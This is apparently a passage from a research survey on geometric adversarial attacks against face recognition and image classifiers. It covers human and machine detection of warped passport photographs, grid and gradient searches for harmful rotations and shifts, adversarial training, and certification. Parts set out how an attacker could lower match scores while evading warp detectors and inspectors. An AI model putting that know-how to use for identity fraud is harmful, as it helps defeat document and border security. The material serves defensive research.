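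The winning matcher blurred each picture before computing the embedding. Dodging attacks with two kinds of gradient-based noise succeeded against it 14.0% and 40.6% of the time. A grid of black lines succeeded 71.1% of the time, and changing the most significant bits of the pixel values succeeded 81.8% of the time.

Blurring is less promising against warps, because it removes fine noise but does not move a displaced eye back. When Xiao and colleagues averaged each pixel with its neighbours, classifier accuracy on stAdv pictures recovered to between 45% and 80%. Once they included the averaging step in the attack, stAdv succeeded almost every time.

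## What people, pixel distances and photo checks notice

An altered enrollment photograph has to get past both the matcher and the official who inspects it. Dabouei and colleagues call their warped faces natural-looking but report no ratings by people. Pixel distance, which is used to limit noise attacks, is a poor measure of how visible a geometric change is.

### Pixel distance and visible movement

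If a sharp vertical edge separates areas of brightness 0.2 and 0.8, on a scale from 0 to 1, moving it sideways by one pixel changes each pixel it crosses by 0.6, or 153 of 255 levels. Noise attacks often limit the change in every pixel to 8 or 16 levels. With bilinear interpolation, a smaller movement causes a proportionally smaller change, so a limit of 16 lets this edge move by about 0.1 pixels and a limit of 8 by about 0.05. Either limit would rule out shifting a whole photograph with such an edge by one pixel, though few viewers would notice the shift.

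The ℓ2 norm, which combines changes over the whole picture, gives equally odd results. If the edge runs from top to bottom of a 112×112 colour crop, moving it by one pixel gives an ℓ2 distance of 153 × √(3 × 112), or about 2,800. Noise that changes every value in the crop by 16 levels gives a similar distance of 16 × √37,632, or about 3,100, although it covers the whole face with grain and the movement changes only one column of pixels.

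Pixel distances also fail to separate small movements from large ones. If the edge moves by five pixels instead of one, the largest change is still 153. The ℓ2 distance grows by a factor of √5, but for fine detail it does not grow at all. When a strand of hair one pixel wide moves sideways over plain skin, two pixels change in each row, one where the strand was and one where it is now, so the distance is the same whether the strand moves 2 pixels or 20.

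According to Dabouei and colleagues, one reason noise attacks cannot include movement is that ℓp norms are sensitive to small rotations, shifts and rescalings. Structural similarity, the score that *FaceGuard* reported for its warped faces, has a related weakness because it compares patterns at the same positions in both pictures.

### How far a feature must move before people see it

*The Effect of Feature Displacement on Face Recognition* (Haig, 2013), reprinted in the journal *Perception*, describes a 1984 experiment on how well people notice when facial features are moved. Observers saw one face at a time and judged whether it was the original or a modified version, with the original shown between trials to refresh their memory. They were most sensitive to the height of the mouth, then to the eyes and then to the nose. They were also quick to detect eyes set too close together but markedly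 insensitive to eyes set too far apart, so an attacker who wants to change the eye spacing unnoticed would do better to widen it.

Applying such results to a face crop requires knowing how visibility depends on picture size. Vesker and Wilson (2013), in *Face Context Advantage Explained by Vernier and Separation Discrimination Acuity*, showed people two artificial faces for a fifth of a second each and asked which had the wider-set eyes. The smallest difference people could detect was a fixed proportion of the distance they were judging (Weber's law), so a threshold expressed as a percentage of that distance applies across picture sizes. People also did 1.7 times better when the eyes appeared in a face than when they appeared alone, because the nose, mouth and head outline gave them reference points.

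*Second-order facial features are processed analytically in composite faces* (2025) reports thresholds for detecting changes in eye spacing and lip height. Five people judged whether a face's eyes were closer together or further apart than in a reference face, or whether its lips were higher or lower. They answered correctly 75% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, when the eye spacing differed by about 3.1 pixels, or 3% of the reference spacing of about 103 pixels. The threshold for lip height was about 5.4 pixels. In an ArcFace crop, where the eyes are 35 pixels apart, these thresholds correspond to about 1.1 and 1.9 pixels. Moving one eye 2 pixels sideways, as in some of the alignment examples above, would change the spacing by nearly 6%, which these observers would usually have detected.

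They had ideal conditions, though, with a reference face and an instruction to look at the eyes or the mouth. In *The sensitivity to replacement and displacement of the eyes region*, people judged whether two faces were the same or different. The researchers had to move the eyes and eyebrows 20 pixels apart or 14 pixels upward, in photographs 300 pixels wide and 400 high, to get about 90% correct answers. *A novel, rapid, quantitative method for face discrimination* (2024) reports that people became less sensitive to differences in facial structure when the heads were turned by random angles of up to 5°.

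An official who inspects photographs usually doesn't know the applicant, which makes small movements of facial features harder to see. Brooks and Kemp (2007), in *Sensitivity to feature displacement in familiar and unfamiliar faces*, found that people detected smaller movements of the eyes and nose in familiar faces than in unfamiliar ones, but familiarity made no difference for the mouth. Many participants could not detect even large movements of the ears.

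### Spotting an edit without the original

Seeing a difference between two pictures is easier than knowing which one was edited. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) tested the harder task in *Detecting Photoshopped Faces by Scripting Photoshop*. They are not the team behind *Amora*, and they studied photo editing rather than attacks on face matchers.

Their edits came from Face-Aware Liquify, a Photoshop tool that locates facial landmarks, fits a mesh to them and moves the mesh according to 16 settings, such as nose width or the distance between the eyes. The grouped landmark attack (GFLM) works similarly, with 17 free parameters. The researchers chose the Photoshop settings at random, then showed 40 people an original and its edited version side by side for six seconds and asked which was edited. After 15 practice pairs, participants were right 53.5% of the time, barely better than guessing.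 They may well have noticed that one mouth was wider than the other without knowing which width was real.

When a professional artist edited faces to beautify them or change their expressions, people picked the edited version 71.1% of the time. Wang and colleagues explain that these edits were meant to be more noticeable. Neither figure applies directly to adversarial warps, because nobody chose either set of edits to lower a match score. A search for the most damaging movements might find combinations that look stranger than random ones, or it might find smaller movements that work and are harder to see.

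### Recognising a distorted face

People can recognise a face even when the distortion is obvious. *Tolerance for distorted faces* (Sandford and Burton, 2014) describes a 2002 experiment in which Hole and colleagues stretched photographs to as much as twice their height, and people recognised the faces as well as before. Discover's *We're Good At Recognizing Distorted Faces* reports that Gilad-Gutnick and colleagues found that making celebrity faces up to 80% thinner or flatter had almost no effect on recognition.

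Sandford and Burton then tested how precisely people know a face's proportions. They randomly stretched or squashed photographs of celebrities and asked students to resize each one until it looked right. In the first experiment, the final height-to-width ratio was wrong by 13.4% on average for familiar faces and 11.9% for unfamiliar ones. In the second, both errors were about 8%, compared with 5.7% when the task was to make a rectangle square. On the ArcFace template, where the mouth is about 41 pixels below the eyes, an error of 8% to 13% equals 3 to 5 pixels. The researchers conclude that knowing a face may depend less on exact distances than on having learned how much that face varies.

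Stretching a face to twice its height, however, does not change the relative vertical spacing of the eyes, nose and mouth, whereas raising only the mouth does. Sandford and Burton describe two other experiments that are closer to the attacks. In 2006, Caharel and colleagues found that altering the distances between the features of famous faces changed an early electrical response in viewers' brains but did not affect recognition. In 2010, Taschereau-Dumouchel and colleagues found that people were poor at matching unfamiliar faces that differed only in the distances between features.

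The evidence on distortion is weaker for the inspector's task of matching photographs of strangers. *Transparency of Geometric Distortions in Face Identity* reports that participants remained accurate for both familiar and unfamiliar faces after stretching, shearing and twisting, although response times changed. But participants only had to say whether they knew the face, which does not require matching two photographs of a stranger.

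In *Face dissimilarity judgments are predicted by representational distance*, participants rated how different two computer-generated faces looked and decided whether they showed the same person. They often judged moderately different faces to be the same person, so people can notice a change in a face and still think it belongs to the same person.

A warped face can look completely natural and still look like somebody else, because a viewer without the original can't know that the nose used to be longer. So even if people fail to spot an edit in a test, the edit may not have preserved the person's identity.

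### When a changed answer is correct

Rotating, shifting or uniformly rescaling a whole photograph never changes who is in it. This is true even of a 30° rotation, which some robustness tests allow and anyone can see. If a matcher was right about the original photograph and gives a different answer after one of these changes, the new answer is wrong, provided the face is still fully in the frame.

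Moving individual features is different because, as Dabouei and colleagues argue, proportions help to tell people apart. If the distance between a person's eyes helps to identify her, changing it should lower the match score. If an attack moved every landmark on one woman's face to its position on another's, the result would combine the first woman's skin with the second woman's proportions. A matcher that no longer recognised the first woman would be responding to a real change.

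The right answer has to depend on what the altered picture still shows, not only on whose face was in front of the camera. Otherwise, a matcher would be wrong if it failed to recognise a woman after somebody had painted another face over hers.

Sandford and Burton note that on many measures, pictures of one person differ more than pictures of different people do. A matcher has to cope with that variation anyway, so as a rough minimum, its decision should not change when a movement is no larger than the differences between ordinary photographs of a person. *Amora*'s warps arguably meet this condition because they came from smiles, although its attackers could also strengthen them beyond a natural smile. For larger movements, the most practical standard is whether people who don't know the person still see the same individual. Friends and fans are too tolerant for this purpose, since they recognise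 faces that have lost most of their width.

To show that a matcher has made an error, an attack study would first have to establish that the unaltered photograph matched other photographs of the person at a realistic threshold. It should then have both the matcher and human viewers compare the altered photograph with those other photographs. If the share of viewers who judged the pairs to show the same person fell only from 90% to 89% after the warp, while the share of pairs the matcher accepted fell from 95% to 60%, that would be good evidence of an error. If the viewers' figure also fell to 60%, the warp would have damaged the likeness itself. The study would also need pairs of different people, because viewers who always answered "same" would make any warp seem harmless.

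A test of impersonation would need viewers to judge that the altered photograph does not show the target. Otherwise the attack may have produced a look-alike, which can fool people as well as machines. A control with random movements of the same size would show how much of the attack's effect comes from the directions the attacker chose.

The main results for GFLM fall well short of this. Because the attack has no displacement limit, some of its successes may have produced faces that people would not have recognised either. This is more likely for the more distorted faces in *FaceGuard*, but for the reasons above, their low structural similarity to the originals does not show whether people would recognise them.

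An attack at a passport office succeeds only if the matcher makes an error, the official fails to spot the edit, and the official accepts the photograph as a picture of the applicant. A study of that threat would have to measure all three.

### Detecting a warp by machine

Wang and colleagues trained a network to find the edits that people missed. They collected real face photographs from the internet, used Photoshop to apply six random edits to each, and trained the network on more than a million originals and edited versions. The network detects only whether a face has been warped, not whether the warp would fool a matcher.

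One version of the detector used pictures at least 700 pixels on the shorter side, and another used 400. Both were trained on pictures with varied compression, resizing and colour to prepare them for photographs that had gone through other software. The table shows each version's error rate on the random edits and on 50 original and 50 edited photographs from the artist.

| Detector | Photographs | Originals wrongly flagged | Edits missed |
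|---|---|---|---|
| High resolution | Random edits | 0.2% | 5.5% |
| High resolution | Artist's edits | 4% | 16% |
| Low resolution | Random edits | 8.4% | 4.3% |
| Low resolution | Artist's edits | 26% | 8% |

In the side-by-side task, the high-resolution detector picked the edited version every time for random edits and 98% of the time for the artist's edits, far more often than people did. Detectors built for other forgeries did not help much. One trained on face swaps and similar fakes flagged only 16.2% of the randomly warped faces.

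Even the 4% false-alarm rate would be a burden in a passport office. Suppose the office receives 100,000 photographs and one in 1,000 is warped. At the rates for the artist's edits, the detector would catch 84 of the 100 warped photographs but also flag nearly 4,000 unwarped ones, so only about 2% of its alarms would be correct. These rates are imprecise because they come from just 50 photographs of each kind. Raising the alarm threshold would reduce false alarms, but the detector would then miss more warped photographs.

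Ordinary image processing makes the detector much less accurate. Uploading the artist's photographs to Facebook, which compresses them, reduced accuracy from 90% to 55% for the high-resolution version and from 83% to 67% for the low-resolution one. Printing and scanning 60 photographs reduced it from 94.2% to 69.2%, and strong blurring reduced it to chance. The detector evidently relies partly on the fine traces that interpolation leaves in a picture, but these traces are not enough, since a version trained only on warped random noise did no better than chance on faces.

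Unfamiliar kinds of warp are also a problem. The artist made a second set of edits with Photoshop's general Liquify brush, which can push any part of a picture in any direction, and accuracy on these was 64%. The edited photographs still tended to score higher than the originals, so a different alarm threshold might have helped. An adversarial warp built with a thin plate spline or a per-pixel field would also be unfamiliar.

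Wang and colleagues also trained a network to estimate the displacement field and reverse it. This reduced the squared pixel error by roughly 40% on the artist's face edits but increased it on the Liquify edits. They did not test whether the repaired photographs gave better match scores.

They also did not test an attacker who knew about the detector, so the 2019 figures describe performance only on edits by people who were not trying to evade detection. An attacker with a copy of the detector could include its output in the attack's gradient calculation and search for a movement that lowers both the match score and the detector's output. Dabouei and colleagues claim that their adversarial faces are hard to detect, but that claim has not been tested against a warp detector either.

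### Photographs that applicants bring

In many countries, people who apply for an identity document can bring their own printed photograph. They can edit it before printing, and printing and scanning then remove some traces of the edits. *On the Impact of Alterations on Face Photo Recognition Accuracy* (Ferrara, Franco and colleagues, 2013) examined how alterations to these photographs affect matchers. The systems of the time tolerated some alterations, but others reduced accuracy significantly, and the researchers called for ways to detect them. In a 2016 book chapter, Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni warned that the effect can be severe when the stored picture comes from a printed photograph instead of a live capture.

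Photographs can be altered without any intent to attack a face matcher. Rathgeb and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of Facial Beautification on Face Recognition*, list thinning the face, repositioning the eyes and resizing the mouth among ordinary retouching. *Impact of Digital Face Beautification in Biometrics* (2022) found that popular filters of this kind, which may widen the eyes or narrow the nose, also affect automatic recognition. A warp detector would flag these photographs too. This helps keep poor reference pictures out of the gallery, but it doesn't show what the applicant intended.

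*On the Human Ability in Detecting Digitally Manipulated Face Images* (Franco, Løvåsdal and Maltoni, 2023) tested whether professionals can spot altered photographs. The 235 participants included border guards, passport officials and specialists in examining documents and faces. They saw 30 pairs of photographs and had to decide whether the left-hand picture in each pair was altered. The right-hand picture was always genuine. Participants knew what kinds of alteration to expect and had no time limit.

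Participants' average accuracy was 58.6%. Ten of the left-hand pictures were genuine and 20 were altered, so a person who called every picture altered would have scored 66.7%. Participants with no relevant training averaged 55.2%, only a few points below those trained in examining documents (59.4%) or faces (57.7%). Those with longer training did not score higher, but none of the training had covered these manipulations. Some participants scored around 80%.

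Beautification was the easiest alteration to detect because it smooths the skin. Geometric distortion was much harder, and the researchers suggest that people mistake it for a slight change of pose. Morphs, which blend two people's faces into one picture, were the hardest. Only 20% to 32% of answers were correct on the two most difficult geometric distortions and the two most difficult morphs. The geometric distortions were barrel and pincushion distortions, which camera lenses produce and which bend the whole picture outward or inward. They did not move any facial feature on its own, so the result is only indirect evidence about attacks such as GFLM.

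Participants also rejected genuine photographs, mostly when the two faces appeared at different sizes. Aligning the pictures first might help. Franco and colleagues plan a tool that highlights proportions and measurements that are hard to judge by eye.

Live capture stops an applicant from submitting a photograph warped at home, provided the office stores the picture it takes. The applicant would instead have to use makeup, accessories or an injection attack.

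An office that still accepts printed photographs could compare them with a live picture taken on the spot. Franco and colleagues' results suggest that the office should not rely on people alone for this comparison, since their participants also had a genuine picture beside the doubtful one. A matcher would have an advantage against dodging, because a photograph that will later fail to match its owner should already fail to match the live picture. This works best if the office uses the matcher that the attacker targeted. A warp built for one network often has little effect on another, so an office with a different matcher could accept a photograph that later fails to match at a border gate that uses the targeted one.

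## Searching for the worst small movement, and training against it

In the ARoFace experiment, random movements of the face crop ruined many matches. An attacker would instead try many movements and keep the most harmful one. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) measured how much this search matters for networks that classify digits and objects. Much of the later work on defences reuses methods from this paper, which was presented at a conference in 2019.

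### Three ways to search

The attacker could rotate a picture by up to 30° and shift it by up to about 10% of its width in each direction, but not rescale it. Three numbers therefore describe any movement: the angle, the horizontal shift and the vertical shift. The largest shift allowed in each direction was 3 pixels on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs in ten classes. On ImageNet photographs, which were 299 pixels wide, it was 24 pixels.

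Gradient ascent starts from a random movement and takes 200 small steps, each in the direction that most quickly raises the loss, a number that grows as the right answer becomes less probable. Grid search tries every combination of 31 angles, 5 sideways shifts and 5 vertical shifts, a total of 775 movements per picture. Worst-of-k sampling draws k movements at random and keeps the one with the highest loss. Only gradient ascent needs access to the network's parameters. The table shows how often ordinary networks still gave the right answer.

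| Movement | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random movement | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Gradient search | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of ten random movements | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Grid search | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

Ten random tries lowered accuracy more than 200 gradient steps did on all three sets. On ImageNet, the gradient search barely beat a single random movement, while the grid search made the network misclassify 59% of the photographs it had previously classified correctly. A grid of rotations alone reduced ImageNet accuracy to 45.0%, and a grid of shifts alone reduced it to 60.4%.

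These movements are easy to see. In a 112×112 face crop, a 30° rotation about the centre would move each eye by about 9 pixels, and a 10% shift would move the whole face by 11. The misplaced landmark in the earlier example turned the crop by only 0.76°. Alignment would also undo most of a 30° rotation of the original photograph. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about the small movements that reach a matcher's network, but they show how much a random test can understate the worst case.

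Engstrom and colleagues tested whether the networks failed only because part of the object had left the frame. They added a black border wide enough to keep the whole picture in view and trained new networks on the bordered pictures. Grid search still reduced ImageNet accuracy to 15.4%, so lost content does not explain the failures.

### Why gradients get stuck

A gradient describes only the slope at the current position. Suppose the loss for one photograph is 0.2 at 0° of rotation, rises to 0.6 at 4°, falls to 0.3 at 9° and climbs to 2.5 at 17°, where the network gives a wrong answer. A gradient search that starts between 0° and 9° climbs to the small peak at 4° and stays there. A grid with a value every 2° tests 16° and 18° and probably finds the failure.

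Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss for individual pictures and found many such low peaks, as well as large flat areas on MNIST where the gradient gives almost no direction. The angles that fooled a network often lay in separate ranges. A network could fail at one angle, classify the picture correctly at a larger one and fail again at a still larger one, so testing only the largest allowed rotation would miss many failures.

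Pixel noise is easier to optimize than movement. Earlier studies found that noise searches from different starting points reach similarly high losses. Engstrom and colleagues suspect that movement is harder because it has only three parameters, which give a search few ways around a low peak in the loss. The results for facial landmarks fit this explanation, since gradient steps on 136 coordinates almost always fooled the FaceNet classifier.

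The gradient search may also have been poorly tuned. On CIFAR-10, it left accuracy slightly higher than one random movement did. If its starting points covered the range as evenly as the random movements did, a search that only moved uphill should have ended with a higher loss than it started with. Its fixed-length steps may have overshot narrow peaks in the loss.

Random sampling works well when many movements are harmful. If a share q of the allowed movements fools the network on a given picture, the chance that k random tries include at least one of them is

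1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

If 5% of the movements in the grid cause an error, the chance that ten random tries include at least one of them is 40%. If 20% do, the chance is 89%. Most pictures had only a few harmful movements, but for a significant fraction, at least 20% of the grid caused an error. An outsider could find an error for those pictures with a few submissions.

In 2018, Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard had more success with gradients in *Geometric robustness of deep networks*. Their method, ManiFool, looks for the smallest movement that changes the answer. It tests several lengths for each step, carries over part of the previous step to get past low peaks, and repeats the search for several wrong answers. To measure a movement, it adds up how much the pixel values change along the way from the original picture and divides by the size of the picture's values. On MNIST, with rotation, shift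 and rescaling allowed, the smallest harmful movements ManiFool found averaged 1.26, against 1.25 for Manitest, a much more exhaustive search. ManiFool took 3.1 seconds per picture and Manitest took 29.5. With shifts alone the gap in movement size was wider, 1.68 against 1.54. They did not run Manitest on ImageNet, so it is unclear how close ManiFool comes to the worst case there.

### Why resistance to noise doesn't carry over

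Engstrom and colleagues also tested networks trained to resist pixel noise. On MNIST, the grid reduced the noise-trained network to 1.2% accuracy, far below the ordinary network's 26.0%. Shifts caused the gap, since under shifts alone the noise-trained network kept 34.1% accuracy and the ordinary one 89.8%, while under rotations alone the two were almost equal. On CIFAR-10, both networks practically failed under the full grid, with 6.0% accuracy for the noise-trained network and 2.8% for the ordinary one. Similarly, the landmark attacks still succeeded more than half the time against noise-trained face classifiers.

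Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, examined a digit classifier trained to resist noise. Its first layer had learned to ignore any pixel value below the noise limit, which was 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. This works against noise because most of a digit picture is black, and noise can't raise a black pixel above the limit. But when a white stroke moves one pixel sideways, black pixels in its path change from 0 to 1, which is too large a change for the first layer to filter out.

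That explains why the training did not help, but not why it made shifts more harmful. Tramèr and Boneh use a simplified task to offer a possible reason. Each picture belongs to class +1 or −1. One strong pixel has an average value equal to the class, and d weak pixels lean only slightly towards it.

Suppose an image has 10,000 weak pixels, each averaging +0.02 or −0.02 depending on the image's class, and each varying randomly with a standard deviation of 1. Their sum averages +200 or −200 with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the right class 97.7% of the time. Noise of 0.04 per pixel can flip the sign of every pixel's average, which reduces the sum's accuracy to 2.3%. A single strong pixel that averages +1 or −1 with a standard deviation of 0.5 also gives the right class 97.7% of the time, and noise of 0.04 hardly affects it. A classifier that has to resist noise should therefore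 rely on the strong pixel.

A shift instead favors the classifier that sums the weak pixels, because rearranging them leaves their sum unchanged. Moving the picture by up to 3 pixels each way can put the strong pixel in any of 49 places, so a classifier that reads one fixed place then finds a weak pixel there and does little better than chance. Tramèr and Boneh prove that no classifier in their task can resist both attacks well. Its error rate, averaged over the two attacks, must be at least one half minus a term that shrinks as the number of possible places grows. They add that real pictures are much more complicated, so the proof doesn't make this conflict inevitable in practice.

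### Training on the worst of ten

One defence is to rotate and shift the training images at random. Engstrom and colleagues found that this helped greatly on digits and CIFAR-10 but hardly at all on ImageNet, where it also lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs by 10 percentage points. Random rotations and shifts seldom include the few that cause errors.

They therefore drew ten random movements of each training picture at every step and trained on the one with the highest loss. The network evaluates all ten but calculates gradients only for the worst, so training takes about six times as long. Searching a full grid would make it take hundreds of times as long.

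Another defence, voting, needs no retraining. The system randomly rotates the submitted picture by up to 15° and shifts it by up to 5% of its width, repeats this several times, and returns the most common answer. The next table shows accuracy before any attack and under the grid attack.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, unmoved | CIFAR-10, grid | ImageNet, unmoved | ImageNet, grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6% | 2.8% | 76.0% | 31.4% |
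| Training on random movements | 90.0% | 58.9% | 66.0% | 32.9% |
| Training on the worst of ten | 91.3% | 69.2% | 76.1% | 52.8% |
| Worst of ten, with voting | 93.4% | 77.3% | 74.9% | 56.5% |

Worst-of-ten training raised ImageNet accuracy under the grid by 21 points without hurting performance on unmoved photographs. Voting added another 4 points but required several network evaluations per picture. Voting works poorly if the network was not trained on such movements. It reduced the ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on unmoved pictures from 92.6% to 80.4% and made the ordinary MNIST network more vulnerable to the grid.

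Kanbak and colleagues also trained on harmful movements, which they found with ManiFool. After one extra pass through CIFAR-10 with these movements, the average size of the smallest harmful movement rose from 1.13 to 1.78. A pass with random movements of typical ManiFool size raised it to 1.55, and a pass with the original pictures left it at 1.10. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by 0.6%. Engstrom and colleagues judge this training less effective than their own, but the two teams used different movements and measures of success.

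*Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml, 2019) adds a penalty to worst-of-ten training. The penalty grows with the difference between the network's outputs for the original picture and the moved one, so training favors outputs that are similar as well as correct. On CIFAR-10, the penalty raised accuracy under the 775-movement grid from 71.2% to 77.5% but lowered accuracy on unmoved pictures from 91.8% to 90.4%. Drawing 20 movements instead of 10 brought little further gain and took about three times as long.

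Gradient search was more useful for training than for attacks. With one version of the penalty, training with five gradient steps per picture gave 77.8% accuracy under the grid search, compared with 75.9% for choosing the worst of ten movements. Training doesn't need to find the worst movement every time, because it repeats the search on each picture from new starting points.

Yang and colleagues also tested networks whose layers treat rotated patterns alike by design. A network built for 90° turns and mirror images reached only 16.9% under the grid, against 9.5% for an ordinary one. Training on random rotations raised the two figures to 71.6% and 58.3%, so the design helped, but far less than the training. An ordinary network trained with random movements and the penalty reached 73.5%. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), however, cites evidence that networks designed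 this way are much less vulnerable to geometric attacks.

### Resisting noise and movement together

A real attacker can use noise and movement on the same picture. In Engstrom and colleagues' tests, the damage from the two roughly added up. Tramèr and Boneh trained networks on whichever of the two attacks was worse for each picture. On MNIST, networks trained against one attack each had 91.4% accuracy against noise and 94.6% against movement, but the jointly trained network had 83.8% when the attacker could choose either. When the attacker could mix a weaker movement with weaker noise, its accuracy fell to 62.6%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0% in the same comparison.

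Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022), in *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations*, let the attacker use the full amount of both movement and noise. They searched a grid for the worst movement, then added noise to the moved picture. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 after several kinds of training.

| Trained on | Unaltered | Movement | Noise | Noise on top of movement |
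|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 93.7% | 25.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Movement | 94.9% | 82.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Noise | 84.9% | 18.5% | 53.0% | 3.5% |
| Whichever is worse | 84.7% | 77.4% | 50.7% | 14.3% |
| Movement, noise and both, at random | 83.7% | 76.0% | 49.5% | 35.3% |

Training on movement alone or noise alone gave the network almost no protection against the two combined. Alternating at random between movement, noise and both gave the best result, 35.3%, compared with 19.4% for training only on the combination. It also lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by about 10 points. Noise accounts for nearly all of that drop, since training on movement alone slightly improved accuracy.

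*Can we have it all?* (Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues, 2021) measured the conflict between resisting noise and resisting movement, using random movements instead of the worst ones. Training on larger rotations steadily lowered resistance to noise, and training on stronger noise lowered resistance to rotation. Training for one and then the other did not give a network both kinds of resistance. A CIFAR-10 network trained to resist noise and then trained on rotations of up to 180° ended with 0% accuracy under noise.

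As a remedy, they increased the rotation range and the noise limit together in stages. Compared with training on the full range and full noise from the start, this raised accuracy under random rotation from 53.7% to 61.4% and under noise from 32.8% to 36.0%. Accuracy on unaltered pictures was still only 65.0%, compared with 92.9% for ordinary training. Much of this loss may come from training for correct answers at every angle, including upside down, which would be unnecessary for a face matcher with working alignment.

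Building shift invariance into a network can also make it more vulnerable to noise. *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Singla, Ge and colleagues, 2021) shows this for a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. If the sum must stay the same under every cyclic shift, every pixel must have the same weight, so the classifier can use only the average brightness. Suppose two pictures differ in average brightness by 10 levels and the dividing line lies halfway between them. Noise of just over 5 levels per pixel is enough to change the answer, however different the pictures look. The paper extends the argument to some simple neural networks.

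More recent work is mixed. *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* (2025) tested layers that respond consistently to rotated or rescaled patterns and reports that they can improve resistance to adversarial attacks without adversarial training. This need not contradict Singla and colleagues, whose proofs concern shifts and much simpler networks. *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (2025) uses movement as a defence against noise. It shifts the submitted picture slightly in several ways, realigns the network's internal maps and combines them. Small rotations also helped, though the maps aligned less well. The method resembles voting and exploits the same weakness that Parlayıcı and colleagues found when they moved noisy face photographs by half a pixel.

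### Training and testing a face matcher

All these defences come from experiments on digits and objects. The closest equivalent for faces is ARoFace, which treats alignment errors as adversarial data augmentation, so training favours movements that are difficult for the network. However, its test on moved crops used random movements. It is unclear whether anyone has trained a face matcher this way and then searched for the worst movement that remains.

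Worst-of-ten training would be simple to adapt to face matching. The developer could rotate and shift each aligned crop in ten ways, by perhaps 1° and 2 pixels instead of 30° and 11 pixels, and train on the version whose embedding makes the largest angle with the person's direction. Yang and colleagues' penalty could become the angle between the embeddings of the original and transformed crops.

A network trained only to reduce that angle could bring it to zero by giving every face the same embedding, and the matcher would then accept every stranger. Training for recognition as well counteracts this collapse, but the embeddings of different people could still move closer together. A test of the defence therefore has to compare matchers at the same false-accept rate, with each threshold reset after training.

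Yang and colleagues prove that resisting movement need not reduce ordinary accuracy, provided that no allowed movement changes the right answer. Moving a single feature changes the face's proportions, which may change the right answer, so a matcher trained to ignore such movements could become worse at telling people apart.

The test itself also changes, because a matcher has no list of names from which to pick a wrong one. Let A stand for detection and alignment, f for the network, x for the submitted photograph and y for the stored one. A dodging search looks for the movement T that gives the lowest match score,

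min over T of cos( f(A(T(x))), f(A(y)) )

and succeeds if that score falls below the threshold. For impersonation, x and y show different people, and the search looks for the highest score. A test should report both, since the two goals are opposed.

In a dodging test, y should be a different picture of the same person, and the attacker may not have it. A realistic test would therefore choose the movement using one photograph of the person and measure the score against other photographs of them.

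Repeated tries can also raise the chance of a false match above the stated false-accept rate. At a rate of 0.1%, 775 independent comparisons with strangers would produce at least one false match 54% of the time. The scores of 775 slightly moved copies of one photograph are far from independent, so the real figure would be much lower, but the highest of those scores is never lower than the score of the unmoved photograph. The threshold should stay where the operator set it for ordinary comparisons, with a limit on attempts as part of the defence.

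Pose estimators, which calculate an object's position and orientation, also return numbers instead of labels. *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (2026) searches for the most harmful combination of rotation and contrast and reports both the typical size of the error and the share of cases that survive. Almost no cases survived extreme changes. A face test could likewise report both how far the score fell and how many pairs crossed the threshold, which would reveal large drops even in pairs that did not cross it.

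Grid search suits this test because it needs only scores, so the test can include the detector and alignment even if gradients can't be calculated through them. Trying each of the 775 movements at five rescaling factors would take 3,875 combinations per pair, which is still manageable. Trying three values for each of GFLM's 17 parameters would take 129 million, so a search over facial features has to rely on gradients or random sampling.

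Even a full grid search misses the movements between grid points. On ImageNet, neighbouring shifts in Engstrom and colleagues' grid were 12 pixels apart, although a one-pixel shift can change a network's prediction. When Yang and colleagues tried about 7,500 movements instead of 775 in some of their tests on smaller pictures, accuracy fell only slightly. That makes large undiscovered weaknesses less likely in those networks, but it doesn't guarantee how they will handle the untested angles and shifts. *Training or Architecture?* (2021) points out that training can't provide that guarantee either, because it can never make a network provably invariant.

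## Proving that no small movement changes the answer

Even a much finer grid than Engstrom and colleagues used would leave gaps, so on its own it could not prove that a network is safe. Suppose a test rotates a face crop by up to 10° either way in half-degree steps, shifts it by up to 3 pixels in each direction in half-pixel steps, and enlarges or shrinks it by up to 5% in 1% steps. That gives 41 angles, 13 × 13 shifts and 11 sizes, or 76,219 combinations. A computer that processes 1,000 crops a second would finish in 76 seconds, but the test would miss 4.2° and every other angle between the steps.

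Checking every combination becomes impractical when facial features can move separately. Five regions with two shifts and two rescaling factors each have 20 parameters in total, and trying five values per parameter gives 5²⁰, or about 10¹⁴, combinations. The same computer would need 3,000 years to check them. Gradient search is faster but can get stuck, so its failure to find a movement that changes the answer doesn't prove that none exists either.

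A certificate is a mathematical proof that no movement within a stated range changes the model's answer on a given picture. It covers movements between the grid points as well as those on them.

### Closing the gaps between tests

The simplest certificate combines a grid of tested angles with a limit on how fast the match score can change. Suppose a matcher has a threshold of 0.30, and a pair's lowest score is 0.35 when rotations are tested every half degree. Every untested angle in the range is within 0.25° of a tested one. If the score can never change by more than 0.08 per degree, it is at least 0.35 − 0.25 × 0.08 = 0.33 throughout the range, so the pair always matches. If the limit is 0.4 per degree, the same calculation gives 0.25, which is below the threshold, so this grid can't prove that the pair always matches, though a finer one might.

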